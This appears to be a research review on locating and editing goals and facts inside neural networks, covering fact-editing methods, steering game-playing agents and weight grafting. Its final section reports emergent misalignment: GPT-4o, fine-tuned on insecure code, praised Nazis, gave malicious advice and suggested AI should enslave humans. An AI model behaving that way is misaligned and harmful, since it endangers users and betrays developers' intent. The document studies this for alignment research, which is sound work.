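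They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to make the model give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Most of the edits they compared this with trained the same number of weights elsewhere in the model.

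The methods differed when the question format changed. Guo and colleagues made the edits with prompts that asked the model to complete a sentence, then tested it with multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. Only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful extent, beating the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. After edits based on output tracing, probes in the early layers could still identify the old sport almost perfectly. Retraining on half the edited athletes then restored up to 63% of the removed knowledge about the others, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. On CounterFact, the lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions.

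The advantage was not universal. When they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most locations worked about equally well.

Guo and colleagues' findings are compatible with Hase and colleagues' result. Hase and colleagues mostly tested each edit on the prompt used to make it, and their rephrased prompts were still unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Edits at many locations can pass that test. Location matters when the edited fact has to reach the model's output by a different route.

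This is encouraging for editing objectives, but the method requires a good understanding of the model's intermediate steps. Guo and colleagues knew that the model had to retrieve one of three sports, so they could train a probe to find it. CounterFact has too many possible answers for that, so they first found the parts of the model that extract the answer and then traced back to the blocks that supply those parts. Editing an objective this way would require knowing what the network computes between seeing a situation and choosing an action.

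### From one edit to thousands

ROME was a tool for studying single facts, and it breaks down when someone applies it over and over. Each edit slightly disturbs other keys, and the next edit starts from the disturbed weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, compared editing methods after 2,000 CounterFact edits to the same model, made in 20 batches of 100. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

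| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.60 | 51.18 | 52.68 |
| MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 |
| BLUE | 99.40 | 96.00 | 76.63 |
| DOW-KE | 99.75 | 97.25 | 71.86 |

Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model choosing between them at random would score about 50. ROME's scores are close to that. The edited model's text also no longer made sense as a description of the new facts. It scored only 0.72 here on a measure of how well it matches them, compared with 41.9 after single edits in Meng and colleagues' test.

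MEMIT handles many edits better than ROME because it makes them as a batch and spreads the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a method that protects other knowledge more strictly. ROME keeps the disturbance to other keys small on average, while AlphaEdit removes any part of the edit that would respond to a set of protected directions.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting (1, 0) means the edit can depend only on the second entry of a key. The change then has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2.5). The target (1, 1) still gives (1, 3.5), and (1, 0) now gives exactly (1, 0). The drawback is that the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) becomes (0, 3.5).

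ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all work in two stages. They first calculate a target activation for a chosen layer, then solve for weight changes that should produce it. The second stage falls short when several layers have to change. When Chen and colleagues measured AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, about a third of the intended change at the chosen layer was still missing after all the updates. Making every update bigger improved efficacy but reduced specificity.

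DOW-KE drops the anchor target. It applies trial changes to all the chosen layers, measures how well the whole model gives the new answers, and uses gradients to adjust the changes directly. The keys and the protected directions still determine which inputs the edit responds to, so training changes only what the edit outputs for those inputs. DOW-KE had the best overall score in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, where BLUE, a 2025 method that uses two anchors, was more specific.

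Higher specificity still comes with some loss of generalisation. As Chen and colleagues protected more directions in Llama-3-8B, specificity rose from 71.59 to 84.63 while generalisation fell from 97.45 to 94.74.

DOW-KE optimises the weights directly, but only in the range of layers that causal tracing had identified for each model, such as layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL. Chen and colleagues didn't compare this range with others, so their results can't show whether tracing helped. They also used only the standard benchmarks. Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice test is closer to ordinary use, where questions come in many forms, and edits that succeeded on sentence completions did not always succeed on this test.

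### Facts that should follow from an edit

Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies which found that editing a single fact in a model often fails to change related facts as common sense would require. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, for example, it would also be in Italy, and visitors would have to travel there to see it. These consequences are called ripple effects.

ROME already had a simple version of this problem. Meng and colleagues reported that its edits work in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change the landmark it gives for Seattle, so changing both takes two edits.

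Someone editing a fact might accept having to edit its most important consequences one by one. That would be much less useful for an objective, which matters mainly through its consequences for what the network does. An edit that made the CoinRun agent turn towards coins only when they were on the screen would change a habit, but the agent would still not be looking for coins.

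## Redirecting agents that solve mazes and play games

Game-playing agents allow a more direct test than fact editing does, because researchers can put two possible goals in different places and watch which one the agent goes to. Researchers can also use these agents to test Wentworth's proposal, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, to point a network's search process at a new target.

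### What retargeting requires

For this to work on a particular network, several things have to be true:

- The network has a concept of the new target. Wentworth assumes this, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's own terms than "human values".
- It has a general search process that accepts different targets. This is his other assumption.
- The target sits somewhere an editor can find, and the whole search takes it from there.
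- The search still works well when the target changes.
- Nothing else in the network keeps choosing actions that serve the old goal.

The second condition is hard even to check. According to the post *Searching for Search*, nobody has a good general definition of search. One critic replying to *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* also expected search to play only a small part. A network might come up with ten plans and choose the best. Most of its competence would then lie in generating the plans, so changing how it chooses among them would achieve little.

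The third condition is complicated because a search process often calls itself to solve smaller problems. Wentworth proposes changing only the "outermost call" and leaving the network free to set its own subgoals. In CoinRun, that would mean replacing the coin as the final target without changing the temporary target of reaching the next platform.

### Steering a maze agent with one activation

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, sees an image of the whole maze at every step, and has no memory. In training, it received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for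 the top right.

A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights at every position in an image. Its output is a stack of grids, called channels, whose positions correspond roughly to places in the image. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. The researchers moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose activity moved with it.

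To test what these eleven channels do, the researchers copied the channels' activations from a run on one maze into a run on another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the researchers checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. That action changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from a maze with cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

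By a second measure, the channels look less specialised. Averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The original eleven affect the actions more than most channels do, but much of their effect seems unrelated to where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues acknowledge some such influence and suggest they may have picked channels that strongly affect behaviour in general.

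They then tried to steer the agent by choosing a square in the maze and setting the activation at the matching position in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step. The agent often walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese.

The edit worked best at drawing the agent to squares near the route from its starting point at the bottom left to the top right, and it worked less well the further a square was from that route. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), shows one maze in which the edit hardly worked.

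Mini and colleagues scored each target square by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for the steps on the direct path to it. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores don't measure how often the agent reaches the target. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at each step has only a 1.3% chance of walking ten steps without deviating, or 2.6% at 0.695, but it could still arrive after a detour.

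The scores also come from mazes without cheese, so the edit had no cheese to compete with. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, which means other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Channel 55 is also not necessary for cheese-seeking, since switching it off weakened the behaviour only slightly.

These interventions steer the agent without changing its weights, so it returns to its usual behaviour as soon as the researchers stop intervening, and the persistence test doesn't apply. Turning the edit into a weight change would take more than copying the number across, because a convolutional layer normally adds the same constant at every position in a channel, whereas this edit changes only one position. Even if someone managed it, the agent would be attracted to one place on the screen, which is a much poorer objective than seeking cheese.

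### Weight edits that blinded a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of a CoinRun agent they had trained themselves. After about two billion training steps, the agent failed roughly one level in 200. Cammarata developed the editing method.

The researchers measured how much each activation in the third convolutional layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success. They then grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few directions that accounted for most of this influence. One direction responded to buzzsaws, which kill the agent on contact, and another to enemies moving left.

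To remove a direction v, they edited the layer that reads it. At each position in that layer's block of weights there is a matrix K, with one row for each input channel and one column for each output channel. The edit replaces K with

K − v(vᵀK)/‖v‖²

This edit is a rank-one change that makes the layer ignore any component of its input along v. Each direction lay almost entirely in one channel, so the edit nearly zeroed every weight applied to that channel. Based on the network's dimensions, that is about 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights.

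The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, broken down by what killed it. The last row shows the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
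| Unedited, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deaths from buzzsaws rose about 34-fold after the first edit, and nothing else got worse. The second edit was slightly less selective, since deaths from enemies moving right rose eightfold. However, enemies can turn round, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent needed to react. CoinRun generates its levels at random, so these results show that the edits generalise to new layouts.

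Neither edit blinded the agent completely. After the first edit, the agent still hit far fewer buzzsaws than it did when they were invisible. Repeating the procedure brought it only about halfway to full blindness before its other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The location they found also depended partly on how they built and trained the agent. They had cut the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the object detectors in a single layer. When they trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features tended to detect irrelevant background objects, apparently because it had memorised how long each level took.

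### Whether an edit changes what the agent wants or what it sees

Hilton and colleagues describe their edits as blinding the agent. This description fits the method, which cuts off a detector well before the network chooses an action. But the failure rates don't show that the agent is blind to buzzsaws, because an agent that still saw them but no longer avoided them would die in the same way. Making the buzzsaws invisible doesn't distinguish the two cases either, if buzzsaws matter to the agent only as things to avoid.

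The difference would show if the agent used the same information for two purposes. Suppose a researcher trains an agent on levels that fork, with the coin on one path. A buzzsaw behind glass at the fork means the coin is on the upper path, and no buzzsaw means it is on the lower one. Elsewhere in the level, ordinary buzzsaws stand in the agent's way. After an edit, the researcher measures three things.

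| Agent | Avoids buzzsaws in its way | Uses the buzzsaw behind glass | Avoids enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No longer sees buzzsaws | No | No | Yes |
| Sees them but no longer avoids them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Damaged in general | No | No | No |

The researcher would first have to check that the agent uses the same buzzsaw detector to spot hazards and to read the sign. If it uses separate detectors, an edit could destroy only the one for hazards and still look like a change in what the agent avoids.

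An agent in the third row might also have stopped treating buzzsaws as dangerous, which would be closer to a change of belief. Another version of the game could test this by letting buzzsaws kill enemies too. If the agent had learned to lure enemies into buzzsaws and still did so after the edit, it would still be treating buzzsaws as dangerous.

Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" for a maze-solving agent by subtracting its activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. They calculated the vector with the agent at its starting square, then subtracted it from the agent's activations at every step. Over 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the agent's probability of turning towards the cheese.

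The evidence suggests that subtracting the vector mostly changed what the agent perceived, although their blog post described it as changing the network's goals. The agent often behaved as if the cheese weren't there, though in a few mazes its behaviour differed. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position. If the vector removed the agent's interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect, as we'd expect if the agent could already see the cheese clearly.

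The +5.5 edit probably works in a similar way, by making the network respond as if there were cheese on the chosen square. If so, the agent's objective hasn't changed. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would leave the agent with an accurate map of where the cheese is and send it somewhere else.

The two kinds of edit can't always be told apart, however. Suppose someone rewired the maze network so that gems activated its cheese channels and cheese didn't. The agent would then go for gems in every maze. Judged by its choices, it would have a new objective, but we could equally say that it mistakes gems for cheese. Behaviour can distinguish these descriptions only if the agent also uses the cheese's location for something other than deciding where to go.

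### Several goals, or one goal and a correlated feature

Mini and colleagues interpret the maze agent as having several goals that different situations trigger. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

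One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to matter even after allowing for the length of the path. Straight-line distance wouldn't affect an agent whose only goal was to collect its reward quickly, because the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. They also found mazes where the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and their blog post warns against reducing its goals to those two.

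But a single goal could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the agent scores every square as 10 minus its distance from the top-right corner, adds 6 if the square has cheese, and goes to the square with the highest score. Cheese three squares from the corner scores 13, so the agent takes it. Cheese eight squares away scores 8, so the agent goes to the corner, which scores 10. The agent appears to switch goals while using the same scoring rule throughout. Cheese gets its bonus because in training it always appeared in the place the agent was learning to reach.

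The data partly support this reading. The cheese's distance from the corner was the strongest of the three predictors, even though in all the mazes analysed, reaching the cheese meant leaving the route to the corner. The same relationship appeared in 13 networks trained with the cheese in areas from 3 by 3 up to 15 by 15. Two more networks, trained with cheese only in the last one or two squares of the corner, never pursued it outside the top-right region.

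Training doesn't determine how a network divides credit between two things that always occur together. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example from CoinRun, where every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the agent's estimate of success should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions predict success equally well in training, but they would behave very differently if someone moved the coin.

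Mini and colleagues also made a vector that drew the agent towards the top-right corner. When they added it and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, each had its usual effect. The two influences are therefore at least partly separable inside the network, though they could still be two terms in one score rather than two goals.

A better test would use mazes with two pieces of cheese. Suppose the agent prefers cheese at A to the corner, and the corner to cheese at B. If it ranks destinations by a single fixed score, it should choose A over B when both are present. If it regularly went to B, the second piece of cheese would have changed how it valued the first, which would be evidence that the situation switches its goals on and off.

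How to edit the agent depends on whether it has one score or several goals. With one score, changing the cheese's bonus would change how the agent weighs the cheese in every maze, but with several goals, an editor who changes the cheese goal still has to find the others.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The maze results concern where the agent is going and provide little evidence about whether it searches for a route. The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

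Two teams studied the DRC, a type of agent that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It has a memory, and the version both teams used passes information through three layers three times before each move. Although the agent isn't given a model of the game, it solves 4.7% more levels when it gets six extra steps of computation before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan with probes. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Each probe used only the activations at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network must have computed these pushes in advance.

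Together, the predictions form paths from boxes to targets. The agent builds several paths at a time, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a short route turns out to be blocked, the agent replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by changing these internal plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested this on harder levels. Their intervention makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises a probe's reading to a chosen level α. If p is the probe's list of weights and the reading h·p is below α, the new activations are

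h′ = h + p(α − h·p)/‖p‖²

For example, if h = (1, 0), p = (1, 1) and α = 3, the reading starts at 1. The edit adds (1, 1) to h, which gives (2, 1) and a reading of 3. To change a planned push from left to up, the researchers raised the reading for "up" and set the readings for the other options to zero.

They tried this with probes for four things. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions and has a maximum of 100. The effect is the percentage of interventions that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. For the best case, they tried every alternative and counted a success if any worked.

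| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move at a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The agent therefore uses the box directions as a plan. Many of the failed interventions would have pushed a box somewhere it could get stuck, and the agent seemed to resist them.

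A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), moves from activations towards weights, analysing those in the network's convolutional layers to explain how the network builds its plans. This is closer to localisation in the sense of the first section, but the paper locates the skill of planning rather than an objective.

A plan is a sequence of future actions, whereas an objective is what makes one plan preferable to another. The agent's response to interventions shows the difference. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it into a worse plan and then stopped intervening, it usually made a better plan and followed it. The intervention had changed the route, but the agent still pushed its boxes to the targets.

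Taufeeque and colleagues also did not find the part that would have to change. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and they found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once and compares them. They conclude, with low confidence, that it improves a single plan by rules of thumb and doesn't search in the strict sense. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, see a strong resemblance to a search that runs from both ends. If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, the agent may have no separate place for storing a target, and Wentworth's second condition would fail in one of the clearest known cases of learned planning.

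An editor could instead try to change the weights that start the backward paths, so that the paths grow from the corners of the room, for instance, rather than from target squares. A changed objective would have to hold on every level, whereas showing the network a false target would only give it wrong information about one. The change would also have to survive the interventions that Taufeeque and colleagues used. If they disrupted the edited agent's plan, it should find another way to the corners.

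## Transplanting goal weights in a Craftax agent

Researchers can train a copy of an agent to pursue a different goal and see which weights change, even if they can't find the original goal in the weights. If copying a few of those changes into the original agent redirects it, those few are enough to install the new goal. They call this transplant "grafting" and first used it to locate skills in language models.

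### Grafting a skill onto a language model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked where a model keeps a skill that it has learned by fine-tuning. They call this problem skill localisation. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a task, keeping both the old weights θ_pre and the new weights θ_ft.
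2. Choose a mask γ, which has a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight.
3. Build the grafted model θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The chosen weights take their fine-tuned values and the rest keep their old ones.
4. Without any more training, measure how much of the skill comes back.

Copying the weights that changed most worked badly when the mask was very small. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore started from those weights and used gradient descent to adjust the mask until the grafted model did well on the task.

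They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with roughly 100 million weights. Grafting fewer than 8,500 of them, or 0.01%, recovered most of the gains from fine-tuning. On single-sentence tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the average score was 91.3 after grafting and 92.0 after full fine-tuning. On tasks that compare two sentences, the scores were 80.9 and 84.3. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, and each graft mainly helped its own task and a few similar ones.

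How compactly a network stores a skill can depend on how it was trained. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task with plain gradient descent, the models contained small regions that carried the skill. With AdamW, a very common optimiser, this happened only when they added a penalty on the total absolute change in the weights.

### Two attempts to retarget the agent

*Searching for Goals*, a 2025 blog post, describes an experiment that applied grafting to goals. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search inspired the experiment, which used an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for increasingly difficult achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, and it was trained for 1 billion steps.

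The researcher first looked for goals in the agent's activations by training probes to predict which goals and subgoals it might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation, because what the player can see and is carrying often makes the next useful task obvious. (The Sokoban probes had outperformed observation-only probes.) Steering the agent along the probes' directions also didn't make it pursue other goals.

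*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals, but the evidence is limited. When the observation already reveals what a probe is meant to predict, the probe can't distinguish a goal from an opportunity the agent has noticed. The steering test used only the directions these probes had found.

In the second attempt, the researcher fine-tuned the agent for another 50 million steps on a reward for one thing, such as killing cows, and repeated this with other rewards. Training heavily penalized the absolute size of the weight changes. The researcher then copied the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured the edited agent's average return under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

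Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one. Agents with 50,000 transplanted weights hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water, depending on which weights they received.

Copying the most-changed weights worked here, though it had worked badly for Panigrahi and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the penalty on changing weights during training. With the penalty, a weight tends to move only if that increases reward enough to outweigh it, so the few weights that move furthest should contain most of the useful change. The experiment therefore shows that a few weights can redirect this agent when training is pushed to change only a few. Ordinary training might have spread the same change across many more weights.

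The grafts did well on efficacy, one of the four tests. They also generalised to some extent, since Craftax creates a new world for each episode. The returns are weak evidence about specificity, because a reward for killing cows doesn't measure whether the agent still pursues its old achievements or has lost other skills. The experiment did not test whether the grafted behaviour would survive further training.

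### Stronger reflexes, with no slot for a new goal

Most of the new rewards were for things the original training already rewarded the first time the agent did them in an episode. For example, an agent that can already kill a cow may only need to do it more often.

The post's author therefore interprets the grafts as strengthening reflexes, similar to the habits described in the first section. On this view, fine-tuning on a coal reward makes the agent more likely to mine coal when it sees some, but doesn't lead it to make a long plan for getting coal.

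One test would be to start a cow-hunting agent in a region without cows. If it only reacts to cows, it should behave much like the original agent until one appears, but if cows are its target, it should go looking for them. Searching could also be a habit learned during fine-tuning, so the test would be more convincing if finding cows required an unfamiliar sequence of actions.

The author also found no common set of goal weights that could be aimed at any target. Different goals seemed to have different sets. This also fits an agent with a collection of habits better than one with a planner whose single target can be replaced. The method can make the agent pursue certain goals it learned in training, but it isn't clear how to use the method for an arbitrary goal.

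*Searching for Goals* suggests that this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned goals about almost anything from their training text. That is speculative, since a model can learn to describe a goal without tending to pursue it.

### Installing a goal is different from finding the old one

A graft can reliably give an agent a new goal without revealing where the old one was. Suppose an agent scores coal 3 and cows 2, with one weight setting each score. It walks towards the highest-scoring visible object, and wanders if nothing scores above zero. Two different edits could make it prefer cows.

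| Edit | Coal and cow in sight | Only coal in sight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes to coal | Goes to coal |
| Raise the cow weight to 4 | Goes to cow | Goes to coal |
| Lower the coal weight to 0 | Goes to cow | Wanders |

Each edit changes one weight, and each is enough to send the agent to the cow when coal and a cow are both in sight. But the first edit changes only the cow weight. The original preference for coal is stored in a different weight and remains intact, so the agent would pursue coal again whenever there were no cows around. Ghosh and Zador's mice likewise kept a trace of their first rule after learning to follow the opposite one.

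The Craftax agent learned its original objectives during its first billion steps, but grafting shows only what changed in the 50 million steps that followed. To find out where an original goal was stored, a researcher would have to disable a candidate set of weights in the original agent. If the set stored an interest in coal, the agent should stop seeking coal for its own sake but still be able to mine it when it needs coal for a torch.

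### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Learned objectives would be easier to find if reinforcement learning left most of a network's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

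Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, and the changes were almost full-rank, unlike the low-rank changes of a LoRA adapter. The researchers then restarted training and updated only the weights that had changed before. With two different algorithms, the new models performed at least as well overall as the fully trained ones, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights had the same values as in those models.

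The same weights also tended to change in different runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They attributed the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

Other researchers soon questioned whether the apparently unchanged weights had really stayed the same. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with large gaps between neighbouring values. Near 0.1 the gap is about 0.0005, so a change smaller than about 0.00025 is rounded away. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a weight might need about 80 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed.

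Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in the more precise float32 format. The models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look unchanged in bfloat16 after the step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also traced the sparsity to the conversion between formats, since the underlying float32 changes were not sparse.

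Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding makes the changes look sparse but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. Common training software keeps a running total in float32, so small changes in a consistent direction should eventually show. They also criticise Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance, which could count a small weight as unchanged even if its stored value had changed. With a better measure, reinforcement learning still left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

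Zhu and colleagues think the real effect is a bias in where the larger changes fall. They compared five models trained from the same starting weights with different data and algorithms. In one group of matrices, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either model of a pair changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The effect disappeared when the researchers rotated the starting weights without changing the network's behaviour. The favoured positions therefore depend partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network happens to use, which is the problem with individual weights that the coin-and-wall network illustrated.

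These results suggest that most of the sparsity comes from rounding, but that a moderate tendency to change certain weights more than others is real. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison suggests that the many tiny changes contribute little to performance on the trained task, but it doesn't show whether they matter for other behaviour.

### Many different sets of weights can learn the same skill

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that even if training usually favours certain weights, a model can learn the same task by changing others instead. They chose 1% of a language model's weights at random, froze the rest, and trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics or on sorting names. They repeated this with 20 random sets. Nearly all the models matched or beat full training, although any two sets had almost no weights in common. Performance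 dropped sharply only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

Training can adapt whichever weights it is given, whereas grafting only copies weights from a trained model. Panigrahi and colleagues got poor results when they grafted small random sets of weights, because each set contained only small parts of a change that the model had learned as a whole. So it may be possible to say where a particular training run put a skill, even if the skill could have gone in many other places.

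Others have found that the choice of weights still matters during training. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked weights by a quantity called the diagonal Fisher:

F_i = E[(∂ log π(y)/∂θ_i)²]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the average is over its own answers. F_i is large if small changes to weight θ_i strongly affect those probabilities. For reinforcement learning, the expected gradient g_i satisfies |g_i| ≤ s·√F_i, where s measures how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt. A weight with a small F_i therefore gets a small gradient whatever the reward is for. (Its change need not be equally small, because optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients.)

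Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest F_i recovered 85% of full training's improvement on a mathematics test, far more than training random sets of the same size. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) found a smaller advantage over random selection when a model learned from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers. Training only the weights that full training had changed most noticeably gave a peak accuracy of 35.10%, compared with 32.92% for an equally large random set and 35.52% for all the weights.

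Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher for their 1% sets than for full training, whereas *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* kept the same settings throughout. Zhang and colleagues also accept that more than one set of weights may support learning.

These language-model experiments tested skills and preferred answers, not what a model pursues when its goals conflict, but they suggest a useful control for Craftax. A researcher could train the original agent on the cow reward again, but let only 50,000 randomly chosen weights change. If it learned to hunt cows just as well, the positions of the transplanted weights would be weak evidence that an interest in cows has to be stored there.

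## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a language model's character

The Craftax agents did roughly what their new rewards encouraged, so an agent fine-tuned on cows hunted cows. Fine-tuning a language model can have much wider effects. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, started to express admiration for Nazis and give malicious advice after they trained it to write insecure computer code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers and users want.

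### Insecure code and its controls

The data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the trained model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the trained model sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports a 50% rate of bad answers for the newer GPT-4.1.

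Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, described in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither made the model misaligned. The educational dataset is the more informative control because it taught the model to write the same flawed code. It differed from the original dataset in what the code implied about its author, who was helping a teacher rather than deceiving a user.

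The amount of data mattered too. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

The effect also occurs in reverse, from text to code. *SoK* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on hazardous text with no code in it raised the rate of security flaws in the model's code by 34%, more than twice the rise from harmless text. The code still worked as well as before.

Writing secure code and refusing to advise crime seem to depend on something shared within the model. If the two behaviours were stored in separate sets of weights, training only on insecure code should have left the model's advice mostly unchanged. Catastrophic interference could have damaged the advice by accident, but that should produce confused answers more than coherent malicious ones, and training on secure code should have caused some of the same damage.

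### Lost restraint or a new character

One candidate for the shared part is restraint. The post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the fine-tuning broke the controls that developers had added to GPT-4o after its original training, so the model went back to its default behaviour. On this view, the fine-tuning taught the model nothing malicious.

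*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives evidence that losing safety training is not the whole cause of broad misalignment. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, had access to a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. If the loss of safety training were the whole cause, the model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. However, it had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have damaged that instead.

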